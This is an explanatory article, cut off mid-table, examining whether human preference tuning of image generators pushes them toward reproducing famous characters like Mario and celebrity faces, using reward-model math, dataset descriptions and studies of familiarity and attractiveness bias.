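# Does human preference tuning reward the reproduction of protected characters and likenesses?

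## How preference tuning works and what counts as a protected character or likeness

Preference tuning is a training stage that comes after an image or video generator has learned to make pictures from text. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they pick, and train the generator further so that its outputs win more of these comparisons. Most of the open-weight models on LMArena, a public leaderboard for image generators, have gone through some form of preference tuning, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The people choosing may like characters and faces they recognize. If so, tuning would reward a generator for reproducing them, perhaps even when the user didn't ask for them.

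Suppose a user types "a video-game plumber jumping over a pipe" and gets two images. One shows an original character, a woman in green overalls with a wrench. The other shows Nintendo's Mario, with his red cap and moustache. In this hypothetical, a rater picks Mario. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) selected 50 popular copyrighted characters for study, including Mario, on the reasoning that famous characters are more likely to have been in a generator's training data.

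The vote records the prompt, the preferred picture and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason. A rater who chose a picture of Mario may have enjoyed recognizing him, assumed that the prompt meant him, or thought the picture was better drawn. All the later steps use only this record.

### From votes to scores

Most pipelines first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers image $y_1$ to image $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

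$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring image about a 70% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula. A single vote for Mario has little effect. But if raters choose Mario-like images over original designs 70% of the time across thousands of pairs, the best-fitting model gives such images a lead of about 0.85. The model will use any visible features that separate winners from losers, and the character's fame is only one possible explanation for the lead.

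A reward model is best thought of as an estimate of the average taste of the people who voted. It predicts individual choices only loosely, because people disagree. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model called PickScore that matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators guessing at the same choices and 56.8% for random guessing.

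*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes preference tuning at its current scale. The researchers work at Arena, which runs a leaderboard where visitors vote blind between images from two models. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. A generator tuned against a reward model trained on only 10,000 pairs beat its untuned version in 53.7% of comparisons, and using the full set raised this to 64.2%.

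### From scores to a tuned generator

Once developers have a reward model, they can apply reinforcement learning. The generator produces several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely. Ban and colleagues drew 24 images for each prompt and turned each image's reward into a weight between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image at the group's average. The update moves the generator toward images weighted above 0.5 and away from images below it. If six of the 24 images for a plumber prompt show Mario and they outscore the others, the next batch will tend to contain more Marios. The update can't reward Mario images if the generator never produces them for that prompt.

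The standard objective also includes a KL penalty. Tuning aims to maximize the generator's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the generator as it stood before tuning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output distributions differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty in language models: it keeps the tuned model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. A strong penalty would keep Mario's share of the plumbers close to what it was in the base model, while a weak one would let that share drift toward whatever scores best.

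Ban and colleagues gave the penalty a low weight, 0.0001 for the generator FLUX.2-dev and 0.001 for Ideogram 4. Their full recipe, which adds other rewards to the preference score, raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 Elo points on the live leaderboard, which gives it roughly a 60% chance of beating the base model in a head-to-head vote. When they tuned on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then fell. At its best checkpoint, the preference-only version of FLUX.2-dev about tied with its base model, and the same approach on Ideogram 4 won only 26.6% of comparisons.

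When they audited 205 failures of an early version of the recipe, they found two recurring faults: garbled or unrequested text, and photorealistic images where the prompt had asked for another style. They did not list copied characters as a fault, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the rubric for judging the images had no criterion for copying.

The choice of prompts also matters. For the reinforcement learning stage, Ban and colleagues rejected prompts that depended on obscure names but allowed widely recognizable ones, and they rejected very short or generic prompts. A detailed prompt naming a famous character could stay in the pool, while a bare "video-game plumber" would probably have been rejected. They also penalized conspicuous additions the user had not requested, but only for the roughly 3,100 of 10,000 prompts they classed as strict. Even under a strict prompt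 for a plumber, an image of Mario might avoid the penalty because he fits the description.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the penalized objective can be rewritten as a loss on the votes themselves. For a vote in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

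where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to output $y$ for the prompt, $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for the same output, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The ratio measures how much likelier an output has become since tuning began, so $s$ plays the part of a score. Lowering the loss makes the winner likelier relative to the loser, with larger steps on votes that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In the plumber case, training pushes toward the Mario image and away from the original design.

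Most current image generators remove noise over many steps and provide no ready probability for the finished image, so a variant of DPO called Diffusion-DPO uses a substitute for that probability. In the reinforcement learning described above, the generator learns from its own samples, whereas DPO on a public dataset trains it on images that other generators made. It could therefore be pushed toward images of Mario that it would rarely have produced itself.

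### Who voted, and on what instructions

Developers who don't gather their own votes rely mostly on a few public collections of human preferences. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) lists Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) series as the primary source of supervision for tuning image generators.

The Pick-a-Pic dataset came from a free web app. Users wrote their own prompts, so they knew what the prompts were supposed to mean. They saw two images and chose one or declared a tie; a new image then replaced the rejected one. Mannering and colleagues quote the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Kirstain and colleagues had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users by the time of their paper. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the second version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

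The HPD series draws on both users and paid annotators. Its first version took about 25,000 choices from the Discord chat server of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the second version, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) collected about 798,000 choices from hired annotators with no special training in art and set no fixed standard for a right answer. Mannering and colleagues found that the second version's instructions mixed "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality".

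*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) expanded the series to 1.17 million comparisons. In the annotated part, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, after passing a test that compared their choices with those of 20 professional artists. The training set kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators, which removes pairs on which people's tastes differ. Ma and colleagues also collected 331,955 images from users of the generator Midjourney and counted those users' own selections as votes.

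ImageRewardDB is the most tightly specified of the collections. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a professional firm and obtained 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 real user prompts. The annotators judged "image-text alignment", "fidelity" and "harmlessness". Fidelity meant being true to the shape and characteristics of the subject, and one worked example was that Spider-Man should have only two legs. Annotators could use a search engine to find reference images for unfamiliar words in a prompt. An annotator who didn't know a named character could therefore still mark an image down for not resembling it.

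Annotators could flag image problems such as distorted bodies, blur, violence and sexual content, but the list did not include copied characters or real people's faces. A well-drawn Mario would therefore not have been marked down under those rules, and Pick-a-Pic's instruction allowed people to choose an image of Mario because they liked him. Mannering and colleagues show that wording can change votes, at least for attractive faces.

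### Recognizable, memorized, extracted, infringing

"Copied," the word people tend to use when they see Mario in a model's output, covers several different findings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

An output is recognizable when a person or a detector identifies a known character, face or logo in it, which requires no access to the training data. Memorization concerns what the model's weights contain. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They call it "extraction" when a user intentionally gets such a near-copy out of the model, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs one, regardless of the user's intent. Infringement is a legal conclusion that depends on matters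 such as ownership and permission, which are not visible in the picture.

An image can reproduce training data, depict a recognizable character, or infringe copyright without doing all three. A generated image of Mario riding a camel through a supermarket may match no training image, so a search for near-copies would find nothing. But he would still be easy to recognize, and Nintendo might have a claim. A near-perfect reproduction of a forgotten stock photograph from the training data is extraction even if nobody recognizes it. Reproducing a seventeenth-century painting that closely would also be extraction, but it would not infringe any copyright in the painting.

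Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that memorization happens during training and that copied outputs result from it. Preference tuning could therefore make a model produce Mario more often without storing anything new about him. The base model may already contain everything it needs to produce him, and tuning may change only how often it does.

A prompt can elicit memorized content without supplying it. The words "video-game plumber," for example, don't specify a red cap with an M on it, so a model that draws one gets that detail from its training. A common objection is that the prompt is responsible for the reproduction. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that its models had reproduced, the company answered that the newspaper had manipulated the models into doing so. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if extraction works only with certain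 prompts, this shows that memorized content is unevenly accessible, not that the prompt supplied it.

Scholars disagree about how much any of this should count in court. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" under copyright law, while Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) take an opposing view in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*.

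"Protected" has several legal meanings. Copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as individual pictures of it. Trademark law protects names, logos and figures that identify the source of a product. Publicity rights, which vary by jurisdiction, protect a real person's identity against unauthorized commercial use. That identity includes the person's likeness, meaning their face, voice or other recognizable features.

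### What the user asked for

A reproduction is requested if the prompt names or clearly refers to the character or person, and unrequested if the prompt is generic and the character appears anyway. Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) made an earlier version of this distinction in *Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, using three categories. Memorization is "explicit intended" when a prompt for Elon Musk returns Elon Musk. It is "implicit intended" when a prompt for Istanbul returns minarets and the Bosphorus, because users expect such features without listing them. "Unintended" memorization covers recurring features that are neither in the prompt nor related to its subject.

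Mario is hard to classify under that scheme because he is so closely tied to the idea of a video-game plumber that he might count as implicitly intended. Some users who type those words surely want him. Kirstain and colleagues note that users often start with an incomplete idea and leave details out of their prompts. In Pick-a-Pic, the voter wrote the prompt and knew whether "plumber" meant Mario, but a hired annotator reading someone else's prompt has to guess. Under the definition used here, Mario is unrequested if the prompt gives no sign of him beyond mentioning a plumber and a video game, though reasonable people will classify some prompts differently.

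One of Pick-a-Pic's sample prompts asks for an "insanely detailed portrait" of Darth Vader. A user who picks the image that looks more like Darth Vader is rewarding the model for following the prompt, which is what the tuning is for. A vote can show a preference for famous characters or people in themselves only if the prompt is generic and the two images are of similar quality.

### The claim in four links

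Put together, the claim that preference tuning rewards the reproduction of protected characters and likenesses is a chain:

1. Raters favor the recognizable. Given two comparably good images, they tend to pick the one with a character or face they know.
2. Reward models learn this, and score recognizable images higher for reasons beyond quality or fit to the prompt.
3. Tuning raises the frequency of such images above what the base model produced.
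4. The added outputs are copies that the law forbids.

Any link can fail while the others hold. Raters might prefer images of Mario, but the reward model might learn to reward only their clean outlines and bright color. If the reward model does favor Mario himself, a strong KL penalty might keep that bias from having much effect on the generator. Tuning might also produce many more images of Mario, but only for users who typed his name. Better prompt following would then explain the increase, without any preference for familiar characters. DPO has no separate reward model to examine, so the second link concerns what the generator itself learns from the raters' votes.

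## Why a taste for the familiar could push a tuned model toward known characters

When a prompt names Mario, preference tuning can make a generator better at drawing him even if the raters are unbiased, because they should prefer the closer match, as in the Darth Vader example. Some recipes reward this explicitly. Ban and colleagues add a "faithfulness" reward to their preference score. A language model turns each training prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, 18 on average, and a second model answers them by looking at the generated image. The reward is the share of questions answered yes. An image that fails the question of whether something is present also fails every question about that thing's details, so a generator that drew a different plumber would presumably lose points for the missing Mario and again for the missing cap and moustache.

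The same pull applies to named artists. Ban and colleagues found unwanted photorealistic images, including one from a prompt for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. To prevent this, they built a detector that cancels any positive preference reward for such images.

In all of these cases the prompt requests the character, so prompt following explains the reproduction. If the prompt only mentions a video-game plumber, an original design fits the words as well as Mario does, so something other than prompt following must explain any extra images of Mario.

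### The typicality-bias account

The best-developed candidate explanation comes from research on text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) study mode collapse, the tendency of tuned language models to give nearly the same answer every time. In their illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the one about the coffee that got mugged each time. Earlier researchers mostly blamed inadequate reward models or the optimization method. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the human preference votes used in tuning. They argue that people favor familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, which they call typicality bias, and that tuning passes this preference on to the model.

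The premise comes from cognitive psychology. People come to like things they have encountered often, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. Research on processing fluency suggests that people also judge material to be truer and better made when it is easy to process. None of this work studied how people rate chatbot answers, so researchers looked for the same pattern in preference data.

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a base language model. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, which would not be expected if they cared only about correctness. The fitted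 weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable under a language model and more helpful, so some of α may reflect a reward for good writing. A second test, on four preference datasets, found that base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This is even weaker evidence, because the test didn't control for quality at all and one of the datasets was labeled by GPT-4 rather than people.

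### From biased votes to a sharper model

Suppose the bias is real and the reward model learns it faithfully. For a given prompt, the reward for output $y$ is then

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the output really is, $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and α says how much raters reward typicality for its own sake. Tuning looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty:

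$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best $p$ looks like. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $p(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

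Solving for $p(y)$, and folding everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into a constant, gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The tuned model is the base model with each output reweighted by its reward. Direct preference optimization aims at the same distribution. Now put in the biased reward. The term $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p_0(y)}$ is just $p_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

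For any positive α, the exponent on the base model's probabilities is greater than 1. This shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. The effect is strongest where many outputs are equally good, because $r_{\text{true}}$ is then the same for all of them and only typicality affects their relative reward.

A generic plumber prompt is such a case. Suppose the base model draws Mario 30% of the time and each of seven original designs 10% of the time, and all eight are equally good. Without typicality bias, all eight earn equal rewards, so tuning leaves Mario at 30%. With α/β = 1, the exponent is 2, so Mario goes from three times as likely as each original design to nine times as likely, and his share rises to 56%. With α/β = 2, he becomes 27 times as likely as each original design, and his share rises to 79%.

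But the same bias can also make Mario less common. If he starts at 5% and ten other designs have 9.5% each, α/β = 1 lowers him to about 3%. Under this account, raters favor the designs the base model draws most often, and each of the other ten is more common than Mario. His fame helps only to the extent that it made him common in the base model's output.

Whether a design counts as "common" depends on how varied the alternatives are. If Mario stays at 5% but the other 95% is split among 95 different plumbers at 1% each, he is the most frequent single design, and α/β = 1 lifts him to 21%. Real generators may be closer to this case, since nothing makes original characters come out the same way twice. At α/β = 1, a design gains share if its base probability exceeds the chance that two independent draws from the base model show the same design.

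These calculations treat each design as a single output, which is right if raters respond to how common the design is. They may instead respond to the probability of the particular picture. If Mario's 30% is split equally among three poses, each Mario picture has a probability of 10%, the same as each of his seven rivals. All ten pictures are then equally typical, so a taste for the typical leaves Mario's total share at 30%.

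### A bonus for being recognized

Raters might also like Mario because they know who he is, whether or not the base model draws him often. We can model this by replacing the typicality term with a fixed bonus $b$ for any image of a recognized character. Optimal tuning then multiplies the base probability of each such image by $e^{b/\beta}$ and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. With $b/\beta = 1$, Mario's odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and his probability goes from 30% to 54%.

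That is almost the same result as typicality gave from the same starting point. The two part ways elsewhere:

| Base model's plumbers | Typicality, α/β = 1 | Typicality, α/β = 2 | Recognition, b/β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario 30%, seven others at 10% | 56% | 79% | 54% |
| Mario 5%, ten others at 9.5% | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Mario 5%, 95 others at 1% | 21% | 57% | 13% |

A typicality bias amplifies only what the base model already favors over its alternatives. A recognition bonus raises Mario's share from any starting point above zero, however the rest of the probability is divided. Real votes could contain both biases. In the second row, setting both ratios to 1 leaves Mario at 7%, slightly above his starting share, because the bonus raises his share more than typicality lowers it.

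An experiment could separate typicality bias from a recognition bonus by looking for a design that the base model repeats often but nobody has heard of, say the same woman in green overalls in 30% of its plumber images. Typicality bias would raise her share as much as Mario's, but a recognition bonus would not raise it.

The bonus can become very large when the KL penalty is weak. In the earlier case, raters pick Mario 70% of the time, which gives him a lead of about 0.85. If β is also 0.85, the ratio of lead to β is 1 and Mario ends at 54%. If β is 0.1, the ratio is 8.5, and a model tuned all the way to the optimum would draw Mario more than 99% of the time, even starting from 5%. Three raters in ten still prefer the original character, but the model would almost never draw it, because the objective maximizes average reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*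 (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

Because $b$ could be any difference in reward, this arithmetic can't establish that raters' taste for the familiar is the cause. A generator that saw Mario thousands of times in training might draw him better than a plumber it has to make up, and a higher reward for the better drawing would have the same effect on the tuned model.

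Narrower output after tuning is poor evidence of typicality bias, because it can have other causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward and finds that the KL penalty only holds it back. Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that language models can be more varied than their target instead of less, depending on the model and the dataset. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 language models through three training lineages and found that the same method affected diversity differently depending on the data that came before it.

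### How far the argument carries over to images

The estimates of α come from text, and their values can't be plugged directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. An exponent of 1.03 can still matter for long texts, whose total log-probabilities may differ by a hundred or so. In the example of the eight plumbers, it would raise Mario only from 30% to 31%. At most the sign of α carries over to images, and even that is a guess until someone measures it there.

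A taste for familiar images is harder to measure than a taste for familiar text, because an image's likelihood under a generator is a bad guide to how familiar the image looks. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models, the main type of image generator, assign the highest likelihood. These were blurry or cartoon-like, although the training data contained no cartoons. Likelihood also tended to be higher for images with smaller compressed files, so simple images scored well whatever they showed. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports a similar problem with another type of model, which gave very high likelihoods to sketches and other images that were rare in its training data. If the HelpSteer test were repeated with image likelihoods, a positive α might mean only that raters like flat color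 and plain backgrounds.

A better measure might be the one in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools* (2024), which calls a visual element typical of a label if the model removes noise from it more accurately with the label than without it. By that standard, a red cap would be typical of "video-game plumber" if those words helped the model restore it. The simplicity of the picture would largely cancel out, because a simple picture is easier to restore with or without the words. A test of typicality bias in images could use this measure in place of $\log p_0$.

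The psychological evidence is also too unsettled to fully support the argument. Liking tends to rise with the first few exposures and fall after many, and people have seen characters like Mario many times. In *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference*, viewers preferred novel paintings to familiar ones overall, though the pattern varied with a painting's content and complexity. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces a varying number of times, then rated those and 24 new ones for how much they thought they would like the person. Repetition made no difference, and the researchers reported substantial evidence against an effect. The faces belonged to strangers seen for a few minutes, so the result doesn't rule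 out a preference for celebrities, but it does mean we can't assume that mere exposure explains one.

Raters may also prefer an image less because they recognize the character. Someone who wants a mascot for a new game would not want Mario, and other people may find him a lazy answer to the prompt. In the model, this dislike is a negative bonus, and b/β = −1 cuts Mario's share from 30% to 14%. On generic prompts, votes from people who like familiar characters and people who dislike them could cancel out, so the average would show neither preference.

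The reward model could instead introduce the bias after people have voted. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) found that image reward models often scored a typical-looking but wrong image above a correct one. In 82% to 91% of pairs, however, most human raters chose the correct image.

A strong KL penalty limits all of these effects. If β is ten times larger, so that α/β or b/β falls from 1 to 0.1, Mario's share rises only from 30% to 32% under either bias. We can't tell from published settings where real systems lie on this scale. The low KL weights that Ban and colleagues report multiply a penalty inside a different loss, with rescaled rewards, so they can't be used as values of β here. Their training also stopped well short of any theoretical optimum, since they ran 150 rounds and kept whichever of five saved versions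 won most often against the base model. The formula gives the direction in which tuning pushes a model and the point the model would reach if tuning ran to completion.

### Whether tuning changes a judge's taste

Developers increasingly use models for some of the judging, as Ban and colleagues did for their checklists and for choosing among saved versions. This is a second way typicality bias could enter. If tuning led a model to favor predictable work, and that model then judged the next generator, the bias could grow with each round even if human raters had only a little of it.

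In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for such a change in text. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. Both families include a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example answers), and a version after direct preference optimization. OLMo-2 also has a version after a final reinforcement learning stage. Every version wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by the probability a base model assigned to each token.

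Training made the writing more predictable. Measured by the other family's base model, stories from OLMo-2's trained versions were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from its base model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. The drop came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then shrank it slightly, from 9.2% to 7.0% for OLMo-2 and from 24.9% to 24.0% for Zephyr. But measured by each family's own trained model, the stories became more familiar after preference optimization. So preference tuning seems to have moved the writing more toward each family's own style than toward what any reader would expect.

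Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, the best estimates show no trained model's preference for the more predictable one growing by even one percentage point over its base model's. The study used only ten prompts, so the uncertainty is considerable, and the data are consistent with growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already favored predictable stories by about 2.5 points, so that preference could have doubled without the study detecting it. The results are still evidence against a strong feedback loop in small language models. However, the judges were general-purpose models answering a question, and a reward model trained directly on human votes could pick up a bias that they didn't.

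Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried and failed to build the pairs that a cleaner test would need, with stories equal in quality and different only in predictability. Raising the sampling temperature made Zephyr's stories less predictable but also introduced errors into some of them, such as a map that both lacks and shows the same river. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they judged the more predictable story better in six. Eight pairs is a small sample, and they chose some of them for being extreme. But if unusual text is more often faulty, some of the bias that Zhang and colleagues measured may come from raters marking down real faults. The same could happen with pictures if a generator's more unusual images of a plumber also have more errors, such as six-fingered hands.

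## What raters and reward models favor in controlled comparisons

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether raters prefer generated images of a known character to equally good images of an original one. Such a test could show raters Mario and an original plumber, equally well drawn and equally true to the prompt, and ask which they prefer. The closest evidence comes from controlled comparisons of related traits. Some concern attractive faces or typical-looking animals, and one compares celebrities whom viewers knew with celebrities they didn't.

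### Raters and attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other half came from a generator trained on the same collection. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

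The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither should rank higher for looking more real. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). This bias was weaker when they judged fidelity (p = 0.028).

These p-values don't show how large the effect is, but a simulation gives a rough idea. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 leaderboard contests between less attractive real faces, with an average rating of 34, and more attractive generated ones, with an average of 68. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, or roughly 67% of matchups won. When the real faces were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only 12 points, or about 52% of matchups. The researchers selected these pairs to create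 the attractiveness gaps, so the simulation shows that attractiveness can outweigh realism but doesn't measure how skewed any actual leaderboard is.

One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and ranking a face first may have led them to find it more attractive.

### The null result for familiar faces

Participants did not rank faces significantly higher when they found them more familiar. This is the study's only direct evidence on recognition, and it counts against the claim that raters favor faces they know. If anything, the evidence is stronger because participants ranked the faces before rating their familiarity. If ranking a face highly raises the ratings that follow, it should have raised familiarity ratings too.

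The result is still weak evidence. CelebA-HQ shows celebrities, but many of them are obscure, and nobody asked the participants whether they recognized anyone. If a participant recognized one star in 20 pairs, rated that face 80 points more familiar than the other face in the pair and ranked it higher, the participant's average familiarity gap would rise by only four points. Random variation in the other 19 pairs could easily hide that increase. With 47 participants, even a strong preference for recognized stars could go undetected if recognition was rare.

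The participants also believed that every face was artificial, so they had little reason to look for real people. People who vote on generated images also know that the pictures are artificial, but they can often see from a prompt whom to expect, whereas the faces in this study had no names. The word "familiar" is also ambiguous, because a participant might give a high rating to an ordinary face that reminds them of many people or to a face they can identify. The study is some evidence against a strong general taste for faces that seem familiar, but we can't infer from it how people vote when they recognize Leonardo DiCaprio.

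### When viewers know who they are looking at

Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing this in *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space*. They showed 24 German students the faces of eight male celebrities, four of them internationally famous (Leonardo DiCaprio, David Beckham, John Travolta and Nicolas Cage) and four famous in Austria but unknown to the students. The two sets of celebrities were similar in age and profession, and each face was a blend of 20 photographs of the same man, which kept image quality even.

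The German students rated the men they knew as more likable (d = 0.90) and more trustworthy (d = 0.91), where d is the difference in standard deviations. These are large effects. Hollywood stars might have more appealing faces, so the researchers repeated the ratings with 18 people in Vienna who knew all eight men. The gap disappeared, with the international stars averaging 3.83 for likability on a six-point scale and the Austrians 3.86. The German students' preference therefore seems to have come from knowing who the men were.

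This is the best available evidence for a recognition bonus, but it comes from only four faces per group. Recognizing a celebrity also brings his films and reputation to mind, so recognition might lower the ratings of a widely disliked one. And the students rated how likable a man seemed, one picture at a time, rather than choosing the better of two images. The two tasks may be related, since Mannering and colleagues found that people tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence for this was weaker than for attractive faces.

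The students also judged the known faces to be less typical than the unknown ones (d = 1.27), so typicality bias and a recognition bonus could pull in opposite directions for faces. Both may operate in the same viewers, since the face rated highest for likability, trustworthiness and attractiveness was an average of 20 celebrities and also the most typical face in the set. Typicality bias would push a portrait generator toward composites like this one, which show no real person, while a recognition bonus would push it toward identifiable people.

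### How much mere exposure can explain

People might like known faces and characters partly because they have seen them repeatedly. Across many experiments, the correlation between exposure and liking averages about 0.26, a moderate effect. In an experiment from *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 people preferred advertising pictures they had seen before to new ones by about half a standard deviation. The effect of exposure is weaker for paintings, according to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*.

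The results for faces conflict. Young describes four experiments that found no effect of repetition on liking. The same participants rated younger faces higher, so the method could detect a difference in liking. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports that people found faces more pleasant the more often they had consciously seen them (d = 0.86). Repetition made no difference when the experimenters kept the faces out of awareness.

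*Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found substantially larger mere exposure effects for things people had perceived without awareness. If so, mere exposure would add little to the appeal of a character like Mario, whom people recognize on sight. If the effect instead depends on awareness, famous characters should benefit from it.

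How much people like something may depend less on how often they have seen it than on how often they have seen the alternatives. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, found that after seeing an item nine times, people liked it more if they had seen the other items fewer than nine times. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect in that experiment. They also compared older studies in which people rated Chinese characters after seeing them nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking was 0.77 when the other characters had appeared three times, and 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times. Those figures come from different experiments, so other differences could explain the gap.

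If preference depends on relative exposure, Mario should gain most in a vote against a new plumber character. A vote between Mario and Luigi would show almost no effect because both are familiar. Datasets that pair images from the same prompt therefore call for caution, since a vote between two pictures of Mario can't measure a preference for him.

### What reward models learn from votes

Mannering and colleagues have good evidence that reward models learn raters' taste in attractiveness. They used an editing model to alter 100 portraits, changing one attribute at a time, such as hair color, face shape or attractiveness, by varying amounts. This produced 16,000 images covering 40 attributes. They then used each reward model to score every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

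Five of the models had learned from human preferences. Two, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and CLIP, served as controls. CLIP had learned to match images with their captions, and developers built several of the preference models from it.

| Model | Trained on preference votes | Correlation with attractiveness edits | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Attractive |
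| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | No | Outside its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Outside its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

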